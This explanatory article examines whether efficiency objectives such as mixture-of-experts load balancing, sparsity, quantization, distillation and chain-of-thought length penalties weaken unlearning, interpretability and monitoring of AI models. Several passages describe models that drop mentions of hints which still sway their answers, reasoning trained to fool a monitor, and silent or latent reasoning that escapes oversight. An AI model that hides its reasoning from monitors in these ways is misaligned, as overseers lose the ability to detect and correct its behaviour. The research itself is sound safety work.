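# Do efficiency objectives in AI training work against unlearning, interpretability and oversight?

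## Efficiency terms in training and what safety work needs from a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train for efficiency objectives as well as good prediction. These are added terms and steps that save compute, memory or tokens, or that regularise the model, which means keeping it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Efficiency objectives are not designed for safety, but they can change where a model stores what it knows and how much of its working people can follow. Much safety work depends on both. Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, interpretability research tries to explain a model by its internal parts, and oversight means checking what a model does and why.

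### How a small extra term can matter

Training works by lowering a number, the loss. A language model's main loss, its task loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. An optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for many thousands of steps. Where developers add further terms, the optimiser lowers a sum:

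total loss = task loss + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

Each R is a penalty on some property of the model, and each λ is a coefficient that the developers choose. The coefficients are often small. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of training on repeated data, uses a coefficient of 0.01 for the penalty on uneven use of the model's parts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) used 0.0001 for a similar penalty in DeepSeek-V4, a pair of models that combine most of the methods described below.

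Even a term with a small coefficient can matter, because a large network has many settings of its weights that do the task equally well. When two settings have the same task loss, their total losses differ only by the extra terms.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a layer of two neurons that stores two features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In one arrangement, each neuron carries one feature. If that arrangement is rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the layer loses no information because rotating back restores the original. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the two networks give the same outputs and have the same task loss, but the first is much easier to read for someone inspecting the neurons one at a time.

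Some penalties break this tie and others don't. Suppose one feature is present with strength 1 and the other is absent. The two neurons then have values of 1 and 0 in the first arrangement, and about 0.71 each in the rotated one. A penalty on the sum of the neurons' absolute values is 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so it pushes training towards the readable arrangement. If the two features nearly always occurred together, the sums would be 2 and 1.41, and the same penalty would push the other way. A penalty on the sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so it favours neither. Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, and the starting weights and the order of the data also affect where training ends up. But this toy example shows that whether an extra term makes a model harder to read depends on the term and on the data.

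### The efficiency terms

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each update a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations or representation. In a dense transformer, every weight in a layer helps to process every token. A **mixture-of-experts (MoE) model** replaces part of a layer with many small networks, the experts, and adds a **router**, which scores the experts for each token and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the outputs of those experts, weighted by score. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes the advantage as separating capacity from compute, since the number of weights grows with the total number of experts, while the compute for a token grows only with the number of experts that process it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights.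 Each of its MoE layers has 384 routed experts, of which 6 process a given token, plus one shared expert that processes all tokens. About 49 billion weights, or 3%, are used for any one token. This saves compute in both training and use, but it doesn't save memory, because the idle experts must still be stored.

Without further constraint, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then receive more tokens than they can process, while the others barely train. Experts usually sit on different chips, so the busiest chip slows down the rest. Developers therefore add a **load-balancing loss**, a penalty that is lowest when all experts receive equal shares of tokens. It acts during training and reduces idle hardware time. Li points to a tension, because useful specialisation among experts may well be uneven, while the hardware runs best on an even load. DeepSeek mainly uses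 a gentler method that adjusts a bias on each expert's score, and keeps the penalty only to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text.

**Sparsity** means that most of something is zero or unused, and the field uses the term in three ways. In weight sparsity, most weights are zero for every input, which saves memory and also compute if the hardware can skip the zeros. In activation sparsity, the weights may all be non-zero, but most neurons output zero on any given input, and the active neurons vary between inputs. This saves the later computation that those neurons' outputs would otherwise require. In expert sparsity, which is the MoE design itself, most experts are idle for a given token, although their weights are non-zero. Developers build expert sparsity into the architecture before training. They can make weights or activations sparse during training, with a penalty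 or a hard limit on how many may be non-zero, and can also make weights sparse after training by deleting some.

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Training pushes weights back up if they keep lowering the task loss, and the rest fade. The setting is 0.1 both for DeepSeek-V4 and by default in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. The optimiser multiplies this by a small step size, so a single step takes at most about 0.002% off a weight in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Weight decay doesn't directly save compute or memory, but it counts as an efficiency objective here because developers use it to regularise the model. It acts throughout training and in any later round that has it switched on.

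**Quantization** stores weights at lower numerical precision by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. Going from 16 bits to 4, for instance, cuts the maximum number of distinct values from 65,536 to 16. The model then takes up roughly a quarter of the memory, and moving its weights around a chip takes less time. Developers often quantize a model after training, but DeepSeek started late in training. Its models computed with rounded expert weights while the optimiser kept updating a precise copy, so the models could adapt to the rounding before release.

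**Pruning** deletes weights, neurons or whole experts that seem unimportant. Developers usually prune after training, and sometimes retrain the model a little to repair the damage. Pruning saves memory, and it also saves compute when it removes whole units. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) describes a very simple procedure that keeps the experts with the largest shares in the mixture, drops the others and rescales the remaining shares to add up to one, with no retraining. However, a part that matters only for rare inputs can seem unimportant on a test that contains few of them.

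**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually used to make a smaller model that costs less to run, but DeepSeek used it in DeepSeek-V4 to merge abilities. DeepSeek first trained specialists in mathematics, coding and other domains. It then had a single student generate text and trained the student to bring its next-token probabilities on that text closer to those of more than ten teachers. Distillation is a separate training run that can start only once there is a teacher to copy. It constrains the student's outputs but not the internal computation that produces them.

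The last efficiency term applies to reasoning models, which write out a **chain of thought** before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the reward depends only on the answer, a correct answer reached in 50 tokens gets the same reward as one reached in 2,000. A **length penalty** lowers the reward for longer reasoning. This saves tokens, and therefore compute and waiting time, whenever someone uses the model.

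*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares quite different forms of length pressure. A fixed limit cuts off any attempt that exceeds it but puts no pressure on attempts that are already short. A target length, written into the prompt, penalises attempts that are longer or shorter than the target. A relative reward favours correct attempts that are shorter than the others at the same problem, so the pressure continues however short they all become. DeepSeek used different length penalties to produce separate modes of reasoning effort within one model.

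The timing of these terms matters for safety work, especially unlearning. Developers normally apply unlearning after a model has learned the knowledge they want to remove, so load balancing and weight decay have already shaped the model. Quantization, pruning and distillation may come later and alter the result.

### Unlearning: knowledge that comes away and stays away

**Unlearning** changes a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge or abilities. The alternative, retraining from scratch without the offending data, is prohibitively expensive for a large model. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes the standard set-up, which uses two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set represents the behaviour it should keep. The task is to find new weights under which the model fails on the forget set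 and behaves as before on the retain set. This is easier if the two kinds of knowledge depend on different weights or different directions in the activations. If they share weights or directions, removing the unwanted knowledge damages the knowledge the model should keep.

A widely used method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or **RMU**. It works on the representations at one layer in the middle of the model. Before unlearning starts, one draws a random direction u and chooses a length c, which together give a fixed target vector c·u. Further training then lowers the sum

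‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

averaged over tokens, where h is the layer's representation, h₀ is the representation in the original model, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part drags the representations of forget text towards a meaningless point. The second holds those of retain text where they were.

Shkabrii and colleagues show that the first part both moves the average representation to the target and pushes the differences between representations toward zero. Their example is a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the representations for both parents become the same vector, the later layers receive the same input for each and must give the same answer. However, this sum depends on nothing above the chosen layer, so the later weights that once turned such representations into answers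 can remain unchanged.

That is one reason to worry about **relearning**, the return of unlearned knowledge after further training, even on unrelated data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives another. RMU changes representations largely along the directions in which they already vary most, and those changes are easy to reverse. Relearning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and train further, but a developer's own later fine-tuning could also cause it.

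Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge measures success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (**WMDP**), a four-way multiple-choice test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Guessing scores 25%. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry in the version now in use. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the test covers knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is close to it or is a component of it. Good unlearning should lower the WMDP score to about 25% without changing scores on general tests, commonly MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

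Li and colleagues note that a high WMDP score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They take a low score as a sign that the knowledge is probably missing, but acknowledge that a model can hold knowledge its answers don't reveal. They also want unlearned knowledge to be irrecoverable even when someone tries hard to get it back. A score of 25% straight after unlearning is therefore the desired result, but it doesn't show whether the model could relearn the knowledge.

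### Interpretability: parts with recognisable jobs

A model would be easiest to interpret if its parts were **monosemantic**, meaning that each neuron or expert responded to one recognisable concept. One could then label the parts and read off what the model was doing. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The 45° rotation above is one way this can happen. A more troublesome way is **superposition**, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

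Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, in which a layer with two neurons must store three features. If the neurons are the axes of a plane, the features are three arrows of length 1 from the centre, spaced 120° apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength t, reading the layer's activity along the first arrow correctly gives t. Reading along either of the other arrows gives −t/2, which is interference. A ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and makes all three readings exact. But when all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and both neurons are at zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features using the layer's activity.

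Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features seldom occur together, but it makes the network harder to interpret. If one of the arrows lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds to all three features and the second neuron to two of them, so neither represents a single feature. Switching off a neuron disturbs several features at once, which also makes unlearning harder. The arrows are known in the toy example, but in a trained model researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions from the activations.

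### Oversight: reasoning that shows what drove an answer

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes oversight as including auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents. With reasoning models, much of this relies on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text and flags anything suspicious.

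Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The first is necessity. Information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones and can return to earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity is the stronger reason, but it applies only to hard tasks and does not guarantee that the incriminating part of the reasoning will appear in the text. Propensity seems more vulnerable to training pressure, and Korbak and colleagues name a length penalty as something that might lead a model to skip important steps.

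**Monitorability** is how well an observer can predict a property of interest, such as cheating, from a model's chain of thought or actions. It differs from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning accurately describes the computation behind the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that explaining a complex medical diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, while a single sentence is enough to disclose that a user's suggestion influenced the answer. A short chain of thought could therefore explain the answer poorly and still let a monitor detect the property of interest.

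*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the requirement differently, into legibility (can a person read and follow the reasoning?) and coverage (does it include all the reasoning needed for the answer?). A model under pressure to be brief could lose coverage even if every sentence it writes is clear. Even complete, readable reasoning is useful to a monitor only while it stays coupled to what the model does. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) regard this coupling as fragile and list compression of the chain of thought among the kinds of training that can weaken it.

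## Three views of how efficiency training affects safety

Some researchers think that efficiency objectives work against unlearning, interpretability and oversight, while others think the same objectives can help. A third group doubts that the objectives have much consistent effect of their own, and attributes the observed changes to implementation details or to models becoming more capable. Hardly anyone defends one of these views about efficiency in general. Most researchers study a single pressure, often the one on written reasoning, and a person could consistently worry about length penalties while hoping that sparsity makes models easier to interpret.

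### Efficiency works against safety

The pessimistic argument is that efficiency training can make safety work harder because neither the task loss nor the efficiency terms measure whether knowledge is easy to remove or reasoning is easy to follow. If the total loss is lower when a piece of knowledge is spread over many experts, overlaps with other features or never appears in the written reasoning, training will tend towards that arrangement.

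Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a length penalty subtracts 0.0001 for each token of reasoning. A 30-token sentence then lowers the reward by 0.003, so including it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.3 percentage points. A step in a long calculation may well do that. A remark that the user seems to want a particular answer is the most important thing for a monitor to see, but it probably won't raise the chance enough if the model would give that answer anyway.

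An experiment described in NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias* fits this pattern. Researchers trained versions of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, to reason at different target lengths, and gave them questions with misleading hints. The models mentioned the hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often in compressed reasoning than in longer reasoning, but the hints swayed their final answers at nearly the same rate.

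Pessimists add that developers may not notice when a model's reasoning becomes less informative. Developers typically judge an efficiency method by how much it saves and whether benchmark scores hold up, and a model can do well on both measures despite this loss. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute argues more broadly that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

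That article accompanied *Loss of Oversight*, the broadest survey of such risks, which the institute published in May 2026. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and academia, and drew on published research and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rated the likelihood and severity of each. They call a problem "likely" if they see a 55–75% chance that it will reach the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. They conclude that current oversight will probably degrade unless someone intervenes, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to replace it.

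Only part of this concerns efficiency. The general causes that Taylor and colleagues give are larger training runs, more capable models, greater autonomy in more complex settings and new approaches to building AI. The last of these includes the pathway closest to an efficiency objective, **latent reasoning**, in which a model works through a problem in its internal activations instead of in text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) names low running cost as one of the method's attractions and reduced interpretability as a drawback. UK AISI warns that if latent reasoning replaced written reasoning, one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear, though the experts disagreed about whether that will happen. Another pathway is memory stored as vectors, which people can't read as they can read notes. This might save tokens too, but Taylor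 and colleagues' concern is the format.

The weak step in the pessimistic case is the assumption that training will damage a property it doesn't measure. An unmeasured property can improve, get worse or stay the same. In the earlier example with two neurons, the same penalty could favour either arrangement, depending on the data. Even if knowledge moves within the model, unlearning methods may still work on it. RMU, for instance, might work equally well whether four experts or forty had helped to produce the representations it changes.

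The claim that nobody notices is also weaker than it was. Since May, UK AISI has tracked several of these properties in its tests of models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This supports the forecast that models would become harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that efficiency is the cause, since successive frontier models differ in many ways. AISI is also tracking properties relevant to monitoring, so a change in where models store hazardous knowledge could still go unnoticed.

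### Efficiency helps, or can be made to

Optimists reply that some efficient designs are also ones safety researchers would want. If only a few parts of a model are active on any input, each part may have a narrower function, and people have fewer parts to examine. Researchers already use this idea to study trained models with **sparse autoencoders**, separate networks that redescribe a layer's activations as a weighted sum of candidate features. They design these networks so that few features are active at once, "because we think these will be more interpretable", as *Methodological disaster zone* puts it. Training a transformer with most of its weights at zero would apply the same idea to the model itself.

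The optimistic case for unlearning is similar. An MoE model is already divided into experts, so if hazardous knowledge collected in a few of them, developers could delete those few. Developers also distil many models anyway, so with little extra work they could apply unlearning to the teacher first and perhaps get a student that never acquired the knowledge.

Even length penalties may have benefits. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, which describes AI companies as likely to use such penalties, found evidence that faithfulness rose with the penalty on MMLU questions with a hint added. The calculation above suggests how this could happen. A length penalty also discourages padding, and if the model gets its answer from the hint, the derivation may be padding and the sentence about the hint may be the useful part.

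Where an efficiency objective does cause damage, optimists think further training might repair it. Anwar and colleagues add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which in its basic form is

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H stands for uncertainty, so the quantity is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour and no monitor. Avoiding a monitor is useful because training a model against one can teach the model to write reasoning that fools the monitor. Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through compression. Monitorability improved in all three.

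The optimistic view infers that if a model has separate parts, they can be controlled separately. This inference could fail in two ways. First, sparse parts may not have recognisable functions. An expert might specialise in punctuation or in a type of sentence, and many such experts would then process text about hazardous biology. Second, switching off a part that does have a recognisable function may still disturb other things. Suppose a neuron responds only to French text, and later layers use it both to choose French words and to guess that the writer lives in Europe. It would be accurate to label this a French-text neuron, but changing it to remove one effect would also alter the other. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) raises this problem for sparse autoencoders, where it is unclear whether features that represent distinct concepts can be manipulated independently. Distillation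 has a similar problem, since a student model can learn whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal.

Successfully training a sparse model to be readable shows that sparsity is compatible with safety work, but it provides little evidence about the models that companies train to save money. A researcher who wants a readable model can choose the kind and amount of sparsity for that purpose, while a developer who wants cheaper computation will choose whatever runs fastest on the available chips.

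### Something else explains the changes

Sceptics can point to the two experiments on hints, which got opposite results even though both pushed models towards shorter reasoning and tested whether they admitted to using a hint. The comparison by Lewis-Lim and colleagues shows that a target length and a reward for being shorter than other attempts are different pressures. The choice of model or test question could also matter. If such details can reverse the result, the claim that "length penalties reduce monitorability" is too vague to be true or false.

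The other sceptical argument is that oversight gets harder mainly because models become more capable. Taylor, in a personal note on the forum LessWrong, calls the general growth in model capabilities the dominant problem for oversight, but describes many of the other risks as more acute and potentially more preventable. Evidence for the role of capability comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which uses two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI found that performance without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

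Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity equals e raised to the average task loss, so on this account the trouble comes from the main term in the total loss, which is the hardest for developers to give up, and the small terms are a distraction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the same link and wants every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

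The age of the trend also supports the sceptics. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks on which models must answer without written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The trend is older than reasoning models, so length penalties on those models can't have started it.

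Other factors may also have contributed to the latest rise in how much models can work out without writing it down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's results, says that Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. No model that the institute had tested before got past about 6 minutes. At the usual rate of one doubling a year, a rise from 6 to 40 would take nearly three years. The two sets of tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something beyond the usual trend contributed. One candidate is recurrent depth, which means running a token's representation through the same layers more than once. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes this as directly damaging to monitorability, but adds that Astra uses only a little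 of it and that OpenAI considers the damage minimal so far.

Recurrent depth is also a problem for the sceptics, because it is hard to classify as either capability or efficiency. It adds computation without adding weights to store. MoE designs are hard to classify too, because they let a developer reach a lower perplexity on the same compute budget. If the lower perplexity lets the model do more without writing out its reasoning, efficiency has contributed to the loss of oversight by raising capability. A study that compared only equally capable models would miss this contribution.

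The ability to reason silently doesn't show that a model does so when it matters, and OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of writing reasoning down from the propensity to do it even when it isn't necessary. Greater capability reduces the necessity, while a length penalty affects the propensity, so both explanations could be right. An effect can also be large even if it is inconsistent. If one length penalty makes a model much less likely to mention hints and another makes it more likely, the average may be close to zero, but a developer has to pick one of them. The argument from capability also has little bearing on unlearning, since it doesn't address where a model stores its knowledge.

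### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement comes down to three questions that experiments could answer, separately for each pressure:

1. Does the pressure move knowledge, or change what a model writes down?
2. Does that change what safety work can do?
3. Can developers alter the pressure cheaply?

Researchers could answer the first question by training models on the same data with different values of λ, the coefficient on the efficiency term, and comparing where they store the knowledge. Pessimists and optimists both expect a difference but disagree about its direction. Sceptics expect any difference to be no larger than that between two runs that start from different random weights, so a fair test needs several runs at each value of λ. Comparing models that companies have already released is much less informative, because those models differ in many other ways.

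A clear difference would leave the second question open. If a higher λ spread some hazardous knowledge from four experts to forty, deleting four experts would no longer remove it, but RMU might work as well as before. Answering the question requires applying the same unlearning method to both models, then measuring how much general ability each one loses and how quickly the knowledge returns under further training. For written reasoning, the equivalent test is to measure how often a monitor catches the behaviour it is meant to detect. Shorter reasoning, or reasoning with fewer admissions, matters only if the monitor then misses more of that behaviour.

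The answer to the third question determines what a developer would do about a harmful effect. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and that at a fixed level of capability, a smaller model that reasons for longer can be more monitorable than a larger one that reasons briefly. But the smaller model takes more compute on every query. An extra 1,000 tokens per answer adds up to a trillion tokens over a billion answers. A repair such as the one by Anwar and colleagues takes a single round of training, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with use unless the repaired model also writes more. Weakening a load-balancing loss would leave some hardware idle.

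## Whether balancing work across experts scatters knowledge

A load-balancing loss spreads tokens over the experts. Whether it also scatters knowledge of a subject depends largely on how much text the training software counts before it calculates the penalty.

### What the loss penalises

Balancing penalties are about as old as large MoE models. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) estimated how many examples each expert received, divided the standard deviation of those numbers by their mean, squared the result and multiplied it by a hand-tuned factor. A larger factor lowered the load on the busiest expert. The common form today is simpler. For a layer with N experts, it is

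L = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where the sum runs over the experts. Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the probability that the router gives to expert i, averaged over the same tokens.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) describes f as a hard count and P as soft probability mass. The difference matters because an optimiser follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A tiny change to the router's weights almost never alters which expert comes top for a token, so f contributes no gradient. P changes smoothly, so the optimiser can lower the loss only through P. The size of the penalty depends on f, so the more tokens an expert already receives, the more a high probability for that expert adds to the loss. The gradient reaches the router and, through the token representations, the layers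 below. It doesn't reach the experts in the same layer, because their outputs don't appear in the formula.

Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. A batch holds a single biology document, and the router sends all of it to expert 1, giving the four experts mean probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Since f is 1 for expert 1 and 0 for the others, the balancing loss is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. If the experts had received equal numbers of tokens, every f would be 0.25 and the balancing loss would be 4 × 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1. With a coefficient of 0.008, the difference of 1.8 adds 0.0144 to the total loss. Keeping biology in expert 1 therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.0144.

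Now suppose the batch holds four documents of equal length, on biology, law, cookery and programming, and each subject has its own expert. The probabilities are the same as before, 0.7 for that expert and 0.1 for each of the others. Each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, and its mean probability is (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25. The loss is 1, the balanced value. Every biology token still goes to expert 1, but this specialisation does not raise the loss.

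The gradient gives the same answer. For a single token with router probabilities p, the gradient on expert j's raw score is proportional to

pⱼ × (fⱼ − Σ fᵢpᵢ)

In the biology batch, this is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21 for expert 1 and 0.1 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.07 for each of the others. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first score and raises the other three. In the mixed batch, every f is 0.25, so the bracket is zero for every expert and the loss has no effect on the router.

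### Counting over one document or over many

Both batches occur in real training. A model's weights change once per global batch, which may hold a thousand sequences of text. No single chip can process that much at once, so the software divides it into micro-batches of a few sequences each. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training frameworks calculated the balancing loss within each micro-batch and averaged the results. They add that a micro-batch usually contains text from one domain, because this makes the mix of data easier to control, so it is much like the biology batch above. If four chips each process one of the four documents, each calculates a loss of 2.8. The average is therefore also 2.8, although the load over all four documents is perfectly even.

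They fix this by adding up the counts from all the chips before calculating the loss. Each chip keeps its own P but uses the shared f, which gives exactly the loss for the whole batch. The chips need to exchange only one number per expert. If a developer has too few chips to process the whole batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over successive micro-batches.

Qiu and colleagues trained MoE models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion weights with each type of balancing, micro-batch and global. With micro-batch balancing, the experts' selection frequencies were nearly the same for English literature, code and mathematics, and none exceeded 0.15. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Chinese legal, literary and general text shared many of the same frequently selected experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code. General English text had fewer frequently selected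 experts.

The models also became better at prediction. For the smallest model, trained on 120 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 8.167 to 8.038. This improvement came from the variety of the text, as the worked example would suggest, and is unlikely to be due to a larger count being less noisy. When Qiu and colleagues calculated f from a random sample of tokens from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch, perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full count.

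Reducing the coefficient had a much smaller effect. With micro-batch balancing, cutting it from 0.008 to 0.001 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. Qiu and colleagues don't report how specialised the experts were at the lower settings, so a weaker penalty might still have changed which experts the tokens went to. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) similarly found across more than 2,000 training runs that the strength of balancing had little effect on model quality within a reasonable range. This suggests that a developer could probably choose a different strength for safety reasons with little loss of quality. It also means that developers can't use benchmark scores to tell whether their chosen setting has changed how knowledge is distributed across experts.

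The bias method that DeepSeek mainly uses is known as **loss-free balancing**. The software adds the bias to an expert's score only when choosing experts, and after each batch it updates the bias by the rule that Teng and colleagues give,

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average over experts and u is a small step. An overloaded expert becomes slightly less likely to win the next token, and no balancing gradient competes with the task loss. But the counts still have to come from somewhere. If they come from the biology document alone, the rule lowers the bias of expert 1 and raises the other three. If they come from the four documents together, it changes nothing. Qiu and colleagues found that the scope of the count mattered even more here than with the loss: perplexity was 8.521 with micro-batch counts and 8.080 with global ones.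 So "loss-free" doesn't mean free of pressure on specialisation.

The penalty DeepSeek keeps alongside its biases applies within a single sequence, the strictest scope, but its coefficient is so small that a gap of 1.8 would add only 0.00018 to the total loss.

Global balancing slows training only slightly. In the 43-billion-weight model it made each training step 5.8% slower, mostly because some chips had more work than others at any given moment. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6%, with little loss of quality. Switching to global balancing partway through training is less effective than using it from the start. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the small model reached a perplexity of 7.199 with global balancing throughout and 7.383 with a two-sequence count throughout. Switching to global balancing after only 10,000 steps gave 7.283, recovering a little over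 half of the difference. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routers settling early in training.

This is direct evidence that an efficiency term can change which experts process a subject. It is less certain whether the term changes where the knowledge is stored. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on how often each expert was selected, and an expert can process many mathematics tokens without being essential to mathematics.

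### Experts that serve whole documents

A stricter test is to delete most of the experts and see whether the rest can still do the work. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) designed a model to pass this test. They wanted to save memory by letting someone who needs only a coding assistant load only the experts for code.

EMO relies on the fact that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. During training, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document and picks the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. It sets the probability of every other expert to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and chooses each token's experts from the pool. This requires no subject labels. Wang and colleagues draw d at random for each document, anywhere from the number of experts a token uses to the full set, because a model trained with one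 fixed pool size did poorly when they kept a different number of experts.

Micro-batch balancing conflicts with document pools because it spreads the tokens of a few documents over all the experts, while pools confine each document to a few experts. With micro-batch balancing, training became unstable, with sudden spikes in the size of the gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore adopted the global count from Qiu and colleagues, which let balancing even out the load across documents while each document kept to its own pool, as in the four-subject batch.

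The researchers trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens, plus a final phase of 50 billion. It has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion process a given token, and each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. They also trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. For each subject in MMLU, they ranked the experts by average router probability on a small set of example questions and kept only the top ones. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts kept, and by about 3 points with 12.5% kept. The standard model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

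The models' answers to one question illustrate the difference. It asked how much longer Harry slept than James, if Harry slept 9 hours and James two-thirds as long. When both models were cut to eight experts per layer, EMO worked out the correct answer of 3, while the standard model repeated the number 2005 over and over. A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the standard model somewhat when many experts remained, but the model's scores still fell sharply as the subset shrank. The choice of experts was therefore probably not the main problem.

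With all experts in place, EMO scored close to the standard model but slightly lower on most tests. It was slightly better on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) and worse on the harder MMLU-Pro (18.5 against 19.3), on an average of nine multiple-choice tests (63.1 against 63.9) and on an average of five tests with written answers (57.9 against 59.7). The largest relative loss was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 12.0 against 13.9. Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model. The losses are small, but a developer competing on benchmarks might disagree.

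The standard model seems to have used global balancing, as EMO did. Wang and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they say that the two models differ only in their training objectives, which they define by the document pools. A note to their results also lists micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of OLMoE, an older model they use for comparison. If the standard model did use global balancing, small subsets of experts became usable because of the document pools, not because of the change in balancing alone. Global balancing let EMO train stably with those pools.

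This also qualifies the result from Qiu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by how each model routed them. The standard model's groups were things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's were subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. Across 24 kinds of web text, the standard model used its experts in similar proportions for most pairs of subjects, with similarities above 0.6 (1 means identical proportions). EMO's similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. So global balancing may let a subject favour certain experts while the model still depends on the others for grammar and common words.

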